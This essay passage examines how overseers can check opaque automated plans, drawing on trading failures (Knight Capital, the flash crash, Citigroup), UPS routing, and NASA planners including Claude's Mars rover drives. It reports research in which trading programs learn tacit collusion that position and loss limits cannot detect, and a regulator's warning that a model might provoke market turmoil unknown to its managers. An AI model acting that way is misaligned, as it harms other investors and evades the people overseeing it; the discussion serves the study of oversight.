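In Go, a strange move that leads to a win is a good move, because winning is the whole goal. Most goals are less clear. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter, which might learn to hide things in the wrong cupboards or under tables. The floor would look clear, and the robot would rate itself highly, which would be correct by its own measure. An overseer who judged the plan by its result would need to know what to check besides visible clutter.

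The possible harm is also limited in a game. At worst, AlphaGo would have lost after Move 37, so DeepMind could wait a hundred moves to find out whether the move was a mistake. If a planner made an equally strange change to a hospital's drug supply, waiting that long would put patients at risk.

Finally, a Go position can be restored after a mistake. After game 4, Redmond and DeepMind's team could set up the position again and try other replies to Lee's move, and the next game began with an empty board. When an agent moves money or sends a message to thousands of customers, its overseer may later work out what the right action was, but can't undo the mistake's effects on everyone involved.

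## Evidence from algorithmic trading

For decades, trading firms have run strategies they could not explain. The best-known example is Renaissance Technologies, the hedge fund company founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. Its researchers searched price records for *signals*, patterns that seem to predict how prices will move. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman reports that by 1997, more than half of the signals they were finding were ones they did not fully understand. The firm traded on these signals anyway if the statistical evidence was strong, though with less money at first. Robert Mercer, who later helped to run the firm, told Sebastian Mallaby for *More Money Than God* (2010) that signals it had traded for fifteen years made no sense, and that otherwise somebody else would have found them.

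If everyone knows that shares that fall on Monday tend to rise by 1% on Tuesday, traders will buy them on Monday and push up the price until little of the gain is left. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a well-known strategy of this kind, which buys the previous day's losers and bets against its winners. Its average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. The signals that remain profitable are therefore likely to be ones most people would not think of.

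An overseer who rejected every unexplained trading signal would lose some of the most valuable ones. But an unexplained signal is more likely to be a coincidence. If researchers test 10,000 worthless patterns and keep those with less than a 1% probability of arising by chance, they will keep about 100. Trading small amounts at first gives them new data to test the signals they kept.

### Limits that ignore the strategy

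Firms can limit the damage from a bad strategy without knowing why it trades. A position limit caps how much a program may hold, an order limit caps the size or price of a single order, and a loss limit stops the program once it has lost a set amount. These limits are invariants, and a computer can check most of them before an order reaches the exchange.

In the United States, such checks are compulsory for broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires these firms to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and to reject orders that look erroneous because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones. The rule doesn't specify the limits, so each firm must choose its own.

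The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains why the checks must come before the trade. If a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes, 120,000 orders worth $720 million go through. That is $6 million a second, so an automatic limit of $10 million would stop the program in less than two seconds.

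The European Union's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, supplements the EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II. It requires trading firms to have several kinds of control:

- Before an order leaves the firm, software checks its price, value and volume, and limits the number of messages the firm sends.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
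- During trading, the trader in charge and an independent risk team both monitor the program. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event.
- In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The regulation calls this "kill functionality".

At the rate in the SEC's example, a program could send $30 million of orders in the five seconds before an alert appeared, so alerts can't replace automatic limits. A kill function also can't reverse completed trades. The regulation therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage their remaining positions, and to be able to shut a program down without disrupting the market.

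Exchanges add their own limits. EU rules reproduced by Better Regulation require trading venues to cap how many orders each member sends per second, and to be able to cancel members' orders themselves. Exchanges also pause trading after large price movements, whatever the cause. The table combines thresholds from a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, SEC official Berman's speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), and CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

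| Market | What triggers a pause | Length |
|---|---|---|
| All US shares | S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes |
| All US shares | S&P 500 index falls 20% | Rest of the day |
| A single US share (2010 trial rule) | Price moves 10% within five minutes | Five minutes |
| S&P 500 futures outside US trading hours | Price moves 3.5% within an hour | Two minutes |

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

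Knight Capital was a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In August 2012, it had a relevant limit but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The failure began in Knight's order router, a program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. A technician failed to install the code on one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

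The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not test the function again. When orders with this setting reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg started and kept sending more orders without detecting that it had already filled the original ones.

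Knight had received 212 customer orders of this kind. In about 45 minutes, the router turned them into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to an order. But the monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

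The technology team then looked for the fault while the router was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

The account that was filling up had a position limit of $2 million. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so if the limit had blocked further orders, it would have stopped the router almost immediately. The SEC also points out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A rule that the router must never trade more shares than customers have ordered would have caught the fault even if nobody had known that Power Peg existed. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but it didn't pass this to the router.

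Knight's engineers could read the program's code but still couldn't find the fault in time. Overseers might not be able to understand a novel AI plan at all. If Knight's engineers had been unable to understand their program, they would have had even less reason to diagnose the problem before disconnecting the router. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance for its staff about when to disconnect a faulty system.

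Knight had also responded too narrowly to an earlier failure. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data for real trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It agreed to pay $12 million over the 2012 failure, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

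### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A market can also fail when every program follows its owner's instructions. A joint report by two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), explained the flash crash in roughly this way. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the report.

At 2:32 p.m., on a day when investors were already nervous about Greek debt, an investment company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was completed. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size, in which people and several programs had taken account of price and time, had taken more than five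 hours.

The 9% rule makes the program sell slowly when volume is low, but volume can rise without any new buyers. If traders pass the same 1,000 contracts to each other ten times, the volume is 10,000, and the program sells another 900. Something similar happened that afternoon, when high-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second) bought some of the program's contracts and soon began selling them on. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

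Some of the usual warning signs were also missing. According to Berman, the number of orders close to the current price, which traders could see, was stable for most of the afternoon. But the total number of contracts in buy orders at all prices fell from about 100,000 in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 a few minutes later. A monitor that tracked only volume and orders near the current price would probably not have raised an alarm until the price was already collapsing.

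At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The price had just fallen by 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Duffy's (2010) Senate testimony for CME Group, which owns the exchange. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes. The program kept selling until about 2:51. The pause gave more buyers time to appear, even though the software had not identified why prices were falling and five seconds was too short for a person to investigate.

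Trading in individual shares then broke down in a different way. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far. Firms told SEC staff that they were hitting limits on positions, risk and losses, and couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or caused by faulty data. Some firms offered worse prices, and many withdrew. Sellers kept selling, and some shares sold for a penny because the only remaining offers to buy were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. Others traded at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

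For each firm, stopping was a reasonable response to prices it didn't understand. But when many firms stopped at different times, they removed the buyers the rest of the market relied on. Berman compares this to a stadium where half the crowd stands up and half stays seated. The exchange's pause worked better because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same moment. An overseer deciding whether it is safe to stop a plan therefore also needs to consider who else is likely to stop.

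Researchers and officials still disagreed about who was responsible. *The Flash Crash*, a presentation based on records of individual trades, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded as they had on the three days before. Berman agrees that they didn't cause it, but says they sold as prices fell and took as much liquidity from the share market as they provided. Neither account mentions Navinder Sarao, a British trader who pleaded guilty in 2016 to *spoofing*, or placing orders he intended to cancel. The case against him included orders from the day of the crash. How much those orders contributed to the crash remains disputed.

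### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of their value, creating an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through Citigroup's systems.

| Stage | Value |
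|---|---|
| What the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Left after limits that traders could not override | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Left after automatic suspensions | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the order | $1.4 billion |

The trader checked the order's value, but a data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 instead of about $7,684. The screen showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. A window then opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were for limits that traders could not override. The trader overrode all the rest with one click, then clicked "OK" on a second window that gave the correct total of about $196 billion.

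The staff who were supposed to monitor trading did no better. Within about six seconds, the system raised 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally handled them was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't act on them. As European markets fell, the covering team called other trading desks and read news reports to find out why. A second monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The second team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

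The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07, about ten minutes after selling began. A risk screen should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if share prices rose, but it showed a growing position of $800 million in the opposite direction. The trader noticed because they knew what the result should look like, and cancelled the order three and a half minutes later, after several attempts. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million.

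The FCA says a limit on the total value of a basket of shares would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. That was nearly 70 times what the London trader meant to sell and less than 1% of what the trader entered, so even an imprecise limit could have distinguished the intended order from the mistaken one.

Citigroup had weakened another control, which stopped its algorithm from trading a share if the price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices more volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. The 2025 edition of *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US industry regulator FINRA, advises firms to make sure that limits return to their earlier values after temporary changes. The 2026 edition also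 advises firms to record why they are still using their current settings.

### How long it takes to notice that a strategy has stopped working

Knight and Citigroup lost money within minutes, and their mistakes were obvious once people looked in the right place. Strategies can also fail slowly. A signal may stop predicting prices because other traders have found it or the economy has changed. The program still sends orders of the usual size and stays within every limit, but it no longer makes money. Its owner has to decide whether the signal has stopped working or the poor results are just bad luck.

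How long this takes depends mainly on the strategy's *Sharpe ratio*, which is its average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its yearly returns. Let *S* be the Sharpe ratio while the strategy is working and σ the standard deviation. A working strategy earns an average of *S*σ a year more than the safe investment, and one that has stopped working earns no more than the safe investment. After *T* years, the average return has a standard error of σ/√*T*, if returns are independent from year to year. The expected average returns in the two cases are therefore *S*√*T* standard errors apart.

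Suppose the owner accepts a 5% chance of wrongly abandoning a working strategy and wants an 80% chance of detecting one that has stopped. The cutoff must then be 1.645 standard errors below the average for a working strategy and 0.842 above the average for one that has stopped. This requires

*S*√*T* = 1.645 + 0.842 ≈ 2.49, so *T* ≈ 6.2/*S*².

| Sharpe ratio | Time needed | Chance that a working strategy loses money in a given year |
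|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 years | 31% |
| 1 | 6.2 years | 16% |
| 2 | 1.5 years | 2% |
| 4 | Under 5 months | Less than 0.01% |

Many investors would find a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 attractive, yet its owner would need more than six years of results to tell whether it works. One losing year is only moderate evidence that the strategy has stopped working. If the chance of that was 10% beforehand, a losing year raises it to about 26%.

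Partial failures take longer to detect because the change is smaller. If a strategy's Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0.5, the owner needs about 25 years to detect the fall with the same reliability. By then, the market will probably have changed again.

Looking at daily instead of yearly returns barely improves an estimate of the average, because each day contains proportionally less information. Making more independent trades does help. According to Zuckerman, Mercer once told a friend that Renaissance was right on 50.75% of its trades. If wins and losses are the same size, distinguishing such a program from one that is right half the time takes about 27,500 independent trades, with the same error rates as before. A program that makes 10,000 independent trades a day would need three days, while one that makes ten would need about 11 years. Overseers can therefore detect gradual failure fairly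 quickly in a plan made up of many small, similar steps, but probably not in one made up of a few large decisions.

A loss limit lets an owner act without first working out whether the strategy has failed. Suppose a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 1 and returns with a yearly standard deviation of 10%, and its owner will abandon it if it falls 15% below its starting value. Ignoring compounding, the chance that a working strategy ever hits the limit is *e*⁻³, or about 5%. A strategy that has stopped working has an even chance of hitting it within about five years. That is slow, but the owner can't lose much more than 15% in the meantime unless prices jump past the limit.

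These calculations assume that returns are normally distributed and that the owner runs the test once, at the end of the period. An owner who applies the same cutoff every month will get more false alarms, so a method designed for continuous monitoring, such as CUSUM, suits monthly checks better.

### August 2007: many similar strategies at once

A loss limit can make an owner sell at the worst moment, particularly if other firms have similar strategies and limits. In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares lost very large sums within days, while the overall market moved much less.

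Khandani and Lo didn't have the funds' trading records, so they simulated a simple strategy of buying the previous day's losers and betting against its winners. They assumed that a fund held $4 of shares it expected to rise and $4 of bets against others for every dollar of its own money. The fund would have lost 4.64% on Tuesday, 11.33% on Wednesday and 11.43% on Thursday, then gained 23.67% on Friday. Someone who started with $100 would have had about $75 if they stopped on Thursday evening, or about $93 if they held on for one more day.

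Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses in an unrelated market. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases pushed up the prices of shares they had bet against. Those funds lost money, and some cut their positions to stay within their own limits, which caused further losses. Khandani and Lo describe this as a hypothesis, but Friday's rebound fits it well, because the losses would have had no reason to reverse so quickly if the models had simply stopped predicting prices.

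A monitor that saw only one fund's results would have detected something very unusual on Wednesday, but not its cause. If the model was broken, the fund should have stopped trading, but if other funds were selling, it should have kept its positions, as long as it had enough money to survive further losses. Identifying the cause required knowing what other firms owned, which they kept secret.

According to Zuckerman, Simons faced this choice at Renaissance. Some of his colleagues wanted to trust the model, but he reduced the fund's positions, reasoning that they had to survive and could always buy again later. The market rebounded soon afterwards, which made selling expensive in hindsight. It wasn't necessarily a mistake, because nobody could be sure on Thursday that the losses would stop on Friday, and the fund couldn't have benefited from a rebound if it had already run out of money.

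### Programs that learn to collude

Firms held similar positions in August 2007 because people had independently found similar strategies. AI could make this more common if firms train similar models on the same data. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that AI might lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and to react in the same way under stress. It also said that a model might learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely, without its managers intending or knowing it.

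Learning programs might also avoid competing with each other. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which several programs with private information about an asset's value learned to trade by trial and error. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they learned to earn more than they would have under competition.

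The researchers found two ways in which this happens:

- *Punishment.* The programs trade cautiously until the price suggests that one of them has traded more aggressively. They then all trade aggressively for a while, which lowers everyone's profits and makes it unattractive to break ranks. This works only when random trading by others is limited, because otherwise the programs can't infer from the price what their rivals have done.
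- *Shared learning errors.* A program tries an aggressive trade, loses money through bad luck and stops trying such trades. If all the programs learn in this way, they all become too cautious. No program is responding to any other, so this can happen even when prices are very noisy.

Limits on orders, positions and losses would not catch either kind. Suppose three programs each have a limit of 500 shares and would each buy 90 under competition, but learn to buy only 60. They are now further below their limits and make steadier profits, so each firm's risk team would probably be pleased. Other investors lose, because prices contain less information and trading costs more.

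The simulated market was simple, and these results do not establish that real trading programs collude. But they suggest that a regulator would have to look at several firms together to find out. Combining their data is difficult. After the flash crash, SEC staff took about three months to assemble comparable records from the different share markets, which is partly why Berman argued for a single record of all orders.

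Even with complete records, the regulator would need to know how the programs would behave if they were competing. Dou and colleagues could calculate this because they had designed the market. In a real market, nobody knows exactly what private information each firm has, so light trading could mean either collusion or weak signals. A regulator might learn more by running copies of the programs in a simulation with an aggressive trader and checking whether they retaliate. This test could expose the punishment strategy, but it would miss programs that trade cautiously because of shared learning errors, since they have no such strategy.

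## Evidence from automated planning in operations research

Trading firms find out whether an opaque strategy works mainly by running it. In operations research, which applies mathematics to problems such as routing vans and scheduling staff, people can often test a computer's plan against a list of requirements before using it, even if they don't know how the computer found it.

A driver for the delivery company UPS typically makes 140 to 160 stops a day in the United States, according to Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*. There are more than 10²⁶² possible orders for 150 stops. Nobody can compare them all, and a driver who receives a computed route usually can't work out why one street comes before another. But it is easy to check whether the route is *feasible*, meaning that it satisfies every constraint. For each stop *i* and the next stop *j*, a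 program checks that

*Sᵢ* + *tᵢⱼ* ≤ *Sⱼ*,

where *Sᵢ* and *Sⱼ* are the times at which the driver should start serving the two customers, and *tᵢⱼ* is the time needed to serve the first and drive to the second. It also checks that the route includes every customer once and keeps every promised delivery time. A route with 150 stops needs a few hundred such checks, however many alternatives the computer considered.

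### Proving that no plan does better

A feasible plan can still be a poor one. For some problems, the computer can also supply a *certificate* that no other plan scores higher. A certificate is evidence that lets someone check a property of a plan without knowing how the plan was found.

Suppose a bakery makes *x* batches of bread and *y* batches of cakes, and can make part of a batch. Bread earns $300 a batch and cakes earn $200, so the profit in hundreds of dollars is 3*x* + 2*y*. Neither amount can be negative, and there are three other constraints:

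- Oven: each batch takes an hour, and four hours are available, so *x* + *y* ≤ 4.
- Sugar: bread needs 1 kg a batch and cakes need 3 kg, and the bakery has 6 kg, so *x* + 3*y* ≤ 6.
- Demand: customers will buy at most three batches of bread, so *x* ≤ 3.

A program proposes three batches of bread and one of cakes, for a profit of 11. The owner can check that this takes 4 hours, 6 kg of sugar and 3 batches' worth of demand, so it is feasible. To check that nothing earns more, the owner doubles the oven constraint and adds the demand constraint:

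2(*x* + *y*) + *x* ≤ 2 × 4 + 3, which simplifies to 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11.

The left-hand side is the profit, so no plan that obeys the constraints can earn more than 11. The certificate consists of the multipliers 2, 0 and 1, one for each constraint. The owner doesn't have to trust the program that supplied them, because wrong multipliers would not prove this limit.

The same method works for any *linear program*, a problem in which the score and the constraints are all weighted sums of the quantities to be chosen. If the problem is to maximise *c*·*x* subject to *Ax* ≤ *b* and *x* ≥ 0, a certificate is a list *u* of multipliers, none of them negative, for which *uA* ≥ *c*. Then

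*c*·*x* ≤ *uAx* ≤ *u*·*b*,

so no plan can score more than *u*·*b*. If a best plan exists, there are always multipliers that prove it is the best.

Routes and rosters are harder because they involve yes-or-no choices, such as whether a van drives from one stop to another. For these problems, a proof of this kind usually leaves a gap between the proposed plan and the limit it proves. For example, a van has to leave the depot and every stop, so its route can't be shorter than the sum of the distances from each of these places to its nearest neighbour. If those distances add up to 80 miles and the proposed route is 100 miles long, no other route could save more than 20 miles.

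UPS's routing program, ORION, uses fast search methods that usually find good routes, because the company didn't have time to look for provably best ones. Drivers leave as soon as their vans are loaded, and Holland and colleagues estimate that one wasted minute per driver per day costs $15 million a year. The methods don't prove that a route is the best, so UPS had to judge them by their results.

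### Watching the assumptions

A certificate proves something about the model, and the model may not match the world. Suppose a café cancels its order, and customers now want only two batches of bread. The proof's arithmetic is still valid, but the bakery will earn 8 from the plan instead of 11. Given the correct demand, the program would have returned a plan for two batches of bread and one and a third of cakes, which would earn about 8.7.

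A monitor can catch such errors by comparing each number in the model with what happens as the plan runs, for instance by checking whether the oven is available for four hours and whether a batch of cakes takes 3 kg of sugar.

The multipliers give some guidance on what to watch. If the oven is available for only three hours, they remain valid and show that the bakery can earn at most 2 × 3 + 3 = 9. The monitor can't ignore sugar, even though its multiplier is 0, because the plan uses all 6 kg. If the bag turns out to hold 5 kg, the bakery can't finish the cakes.

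Optimised plans are often fragile because a program that maximises profit tends to use up whatever is available, leaving little room for errors in the model. UPS lets its planners add a safety margin to delivery times where traffic is bad, although this makes the route slightly worse according to the model.

### The routes that drivers couldn't use

UPS's first attempt at computed routes failed because the model left out too much. Its team followed the routes in a car for several months and concluded that drivers could not use them. The program scheduled deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, when drivers were supposed to return to collect packages. It ignored the order in which staff had loaded the van, so drivers would have had to search for packages. Its maps also put some customers in the wrong place.

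A feasibility check would have passed these routes, because nobody had written down the missing requirements. After about a century of deliveries, UPS had few explicit rules for what made a good route, so team members spent months building routes by hand for a single driver's area to find out. They then limited how far each customer's stop could move from its usual place in the delivery order, and added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets.

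Some of the drivers' habits were inefficient, though. During a demonstration ride in October 2007, UPS's vice president of industrial engineering stopped halfway and asked whether the company had been rewarding drivers for doing the wrong thing for years. In one example, ORION's route was 30 miles shorter than the driver's, partly because it visited two neighbourhoods once each instead of twice. Holland and colleagues expected the system to save 100 million miles a year once every US driver used it.

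UPS tested ORION on every route at a depot with about 20 drivers, so that savings on one route couldn't hide losses on another. At first, the depot as a whole did no better, and the benefits appeared only after the team corrected the maps and other data. During the later rollout, each depot had to maintain a set improvement for at least two weeks before the team moved to the next.

Keeping customers near their usual place in the order suited the way staff load the vans. Holland and colleagues say it also made the routes feel more familiar, which helped drivers adjust. A robot driver would still need a sensibly loaded van but not a familiar route.

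### When people override the computer

A person who rejects a computed plan may know something the model leaves out, or the plan may just look wrong to them. An overseer should treat these cases differently, but it can be hard to tell which one applies.

*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied Alibaba warehouses where a program tells workers which box to use for an order and in what sequence to pack the items. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which made packing slower overall. The researchers attribute some of these departures to workers having better information than the program, and others to workers being unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly.

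The researchers then trained a program to predict when workers were likely to switch to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages beforehand. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new method or the old one. Among packages with a high predicted risk of a switch, the new method reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%.

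The original program focused on filling boxes efficiently. A worker who chose a larger box may have had no special information about the order and just found the tight arrangement too fiddly. But fiddly packing takes time, so even some of the departures that look like mere reluctance showed that the model had left out packing time.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) describe an experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants could override the decisions of a data-driven tool. The overrides lowered profits overall, but they helped with products whose sales were still growing. This may be because the tool has less past data on such products, which makes a merchant's own knowledge more useful.

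At UPS, some drivers still do better than ORION. Holland told the website Dataversity that the company encourages them to do what they believe is right when the algorithm isn't perfect. Other drivers dislike the system because its routes don't always look reasonable to them. Holland and colleagues don't report how often drivers depart from the routes, so it is hard to say which group is larger.

Amazon's data has a similar limitation, because it omits the routes the software had proposed and the drivers' reasons for changing them. In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released more than 9,000 routes that Amazon drivers had completed, and held a contest to predict the order in which experienced drivers visit their stops. The winners, Cook, Held and Helsgaun, used the data to infer rules about how drivers move between neighbourhoods, then gave those rules to a route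 optimiser as constraints. This is a good way to capture knowledge that drivers have never written down, but it can also copy their bad habits.

### Telling the two kinds of override apart

An overseer can start by asking people why they departed from a plan. UPS asks drivers who depart from a route for the reason, such as construction or a traffic delay, and uses the answer to improve the algorithm if the driver's route was better, according to the Harvard D3 website. But people can invent a reason afterwards, so the overseer should also test it.

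One way to test a change to the plan is to add the reason for it to the model and run the program again. Suppose the baker makes only two batches of bread because the café has cancelled. If the owner lowers the demand limit from 3 to 2, the program also proposes two batches, so the baker was right about the bread. Now suppose nobody has cancelled, and the baker makes two batches of bread and one of cakes because three to one looks lopsided. There is no new fact to add, so the program gives the same plan as before, and the baker's change reduces the profit from 11 to 8.

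People can't always put what they know into words. A driver may avoid a street at three o'clock without remembering that a school lets out then. If several drivers who know the street avoid it at that time and newcomers don't, the experienced drivers probably know something that isn't on the map. But if drivers reject unusual-looking routes everywhere, and do so less often as they get used to the system, they are probably reacting to the unfamiliarity.

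Comparing overridden orders with the rest can make overriding look worse than it is, because workers may override the computer more often when an order is awkward, and an awkward order would take longer to pack anyway. A company can avoid this by accepting a random half of the overrides and following the computer's plan in the other half, as long as neither choice is dangerous.

An overseer of a plan that will run only once can't do this, so the stated reason and the rerun of the model matter more. If the reason is correct, the overseer has also found a false assumption in the model, which may affect later steps that nobody has questioned yet. Accepting the override without correcting the model would leave those steps unchanged.

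### Checking a route on Mars

In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Anthropic's model Claude to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude studied orbital images and data on the slope of the ground, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and chose a series of waypoints for the rover to follow.

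Engineers on Earth could not have stopped the rover quickly if something had gone wrong during the drive. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the signal delay as about 20 minutes each way. Even if engineers had watched constantly and reacted instantly, a stop command would have arrived about 40 minutes after the first sign of trouble. The second drive lasted two and a half hours at an average of about 1.6 metres a minute, so the rover could have gone another 65 metres by then. The engineers therefore had to do most of their checking before they sent the plan.

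The engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. According to Anthropic, this simulation projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. Ground-level images showed the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor more clearly, so the rover's drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. During the drive, the rover's own navigation system could steer around obstacles between waypoints.

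If Anthropic is right that Claude had not seen the ground images, the drivers' change is a clear case of an override that used extra information. JPL gives a slightly different account, saying that the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on. An overseer needs to know which account is true, because missing images can be supplied next time, but if the planner had them and still chose a coarser route, its judgement may be at fault.

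The drives are only weak evidence about plans that people can't follow. Human drivers have planned rover routes for decades, and they could see what each of Claude's waypoints was for. Claude's main contribution was speed, since the engineers estimate that it will halve their route-planning time. But the simulation would work the same way on a route that nobody understood, as long as its model of the rover and the ground was accurate.

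### The fault that stopped Remote Agent

Much earlier, on 17 May 1999, a NASA planning system called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, an experimental probe. Ground staff normally sent spacecraft long lists of timed commands, but they could give Remote Agent goals, such as running the engine for at most 12 hours. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, who built and ran the system, describe its three parts in *Remote Agent Experiment* (2000). A planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks, an executive carried out the tasks, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to detect faults.

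The spacecraft's regular team was less comfortable with the planner than with Remote Agent's other components, so the developers ran an identical copy of it on the ground. Soon after the experiment began, the planner in space started abandoning partial plans and trying again far more often than the copy had. This worried the developers, but the resulting plan was correct. They later traced the behaviour to a difference in inputs rather than a fault. The list of asteroids to photograph was different on the spacecraft, so the two planners had been solving slightly different problems.

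The serious problem came the next morning, when the developers realised at around 7 a.m. that Remote Agent had not sent the command to turn off the engine. The spacecraft and the rest of the system seemed healthy. The developers had prepared a list of the commands they expected, and the missing command was much better evidence of a fault than the planner's unusual search had been.

The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, so they had time to investigate. They used Remote Agent's ability to accept simple commands to gather more information, then stopped the experiment. By late afternoon, they had found the cause in the executive. Two of its tasks were each waiting for the other, a situation called a *deadlock*. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how this could happen:

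1. Task A checks whether a new message has arrived. None has, so it prepares to wait for one.
2. Just before task A starts waiting, task B sends the message.
3. Task A starts waiting for a message that has already come and gone.
4. Task B waits for a reply from task A, which never comes.

The usual fix is to make checking and waiting a single uninterruptible operation. The fault depended on such precise timing that it had not appeared in more than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight system testbed.

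The developers wrote a fix, but the Deep Space 1 project decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. They judged that the fault was very unlikely to recur in a short run. Instead, they designed a new six-hour experiment overnight and prepared a procedure in case the deadlock happened again. The experiment ran on Friday, and the two runs together met all of NASA's goals for testing the system.

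Meanwhile, Havelund and colleagues tried to find the fault without being told where it was. One group picked out about 700 lines of suspicious code over Friday and Saturday. A second group turned the important parts into a simplified model and ran a *model checker*, a program that works through every possible order of events in a model. By Sunday, the checker had found the deadlock. Ordinary tests try only some of these orders, so they can easily miss one that rarely occurs.

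The researchers had found an error with the same pattern in another part of the executive in 1997. The code that failed in space was written after that check and was never checked in the same way. A proof about one part of a system, like a certificate for a plan, doesn't protect the parts it doesn't cover. The plan for the engine was sound, and even a perfect proof of its quality would not have shown that the executive was about to get stuck.

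The planner's tests had also relied on some wrong assumptions about the spacecraft, including that turning it would take at most 20 minutes, when some turns could take over an hour. The developers shortened the main experiment from six days to two, which removed the spare time between activities. The planner then sometimes failed to find a plan within its time limit.

During Friday's run, a message about the engine got lost before it reached Remote Agent. The system kept working from an estimate of the engine's state that was no longer correct, though this time the mistake did no harm.

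### Southwest's missing crews

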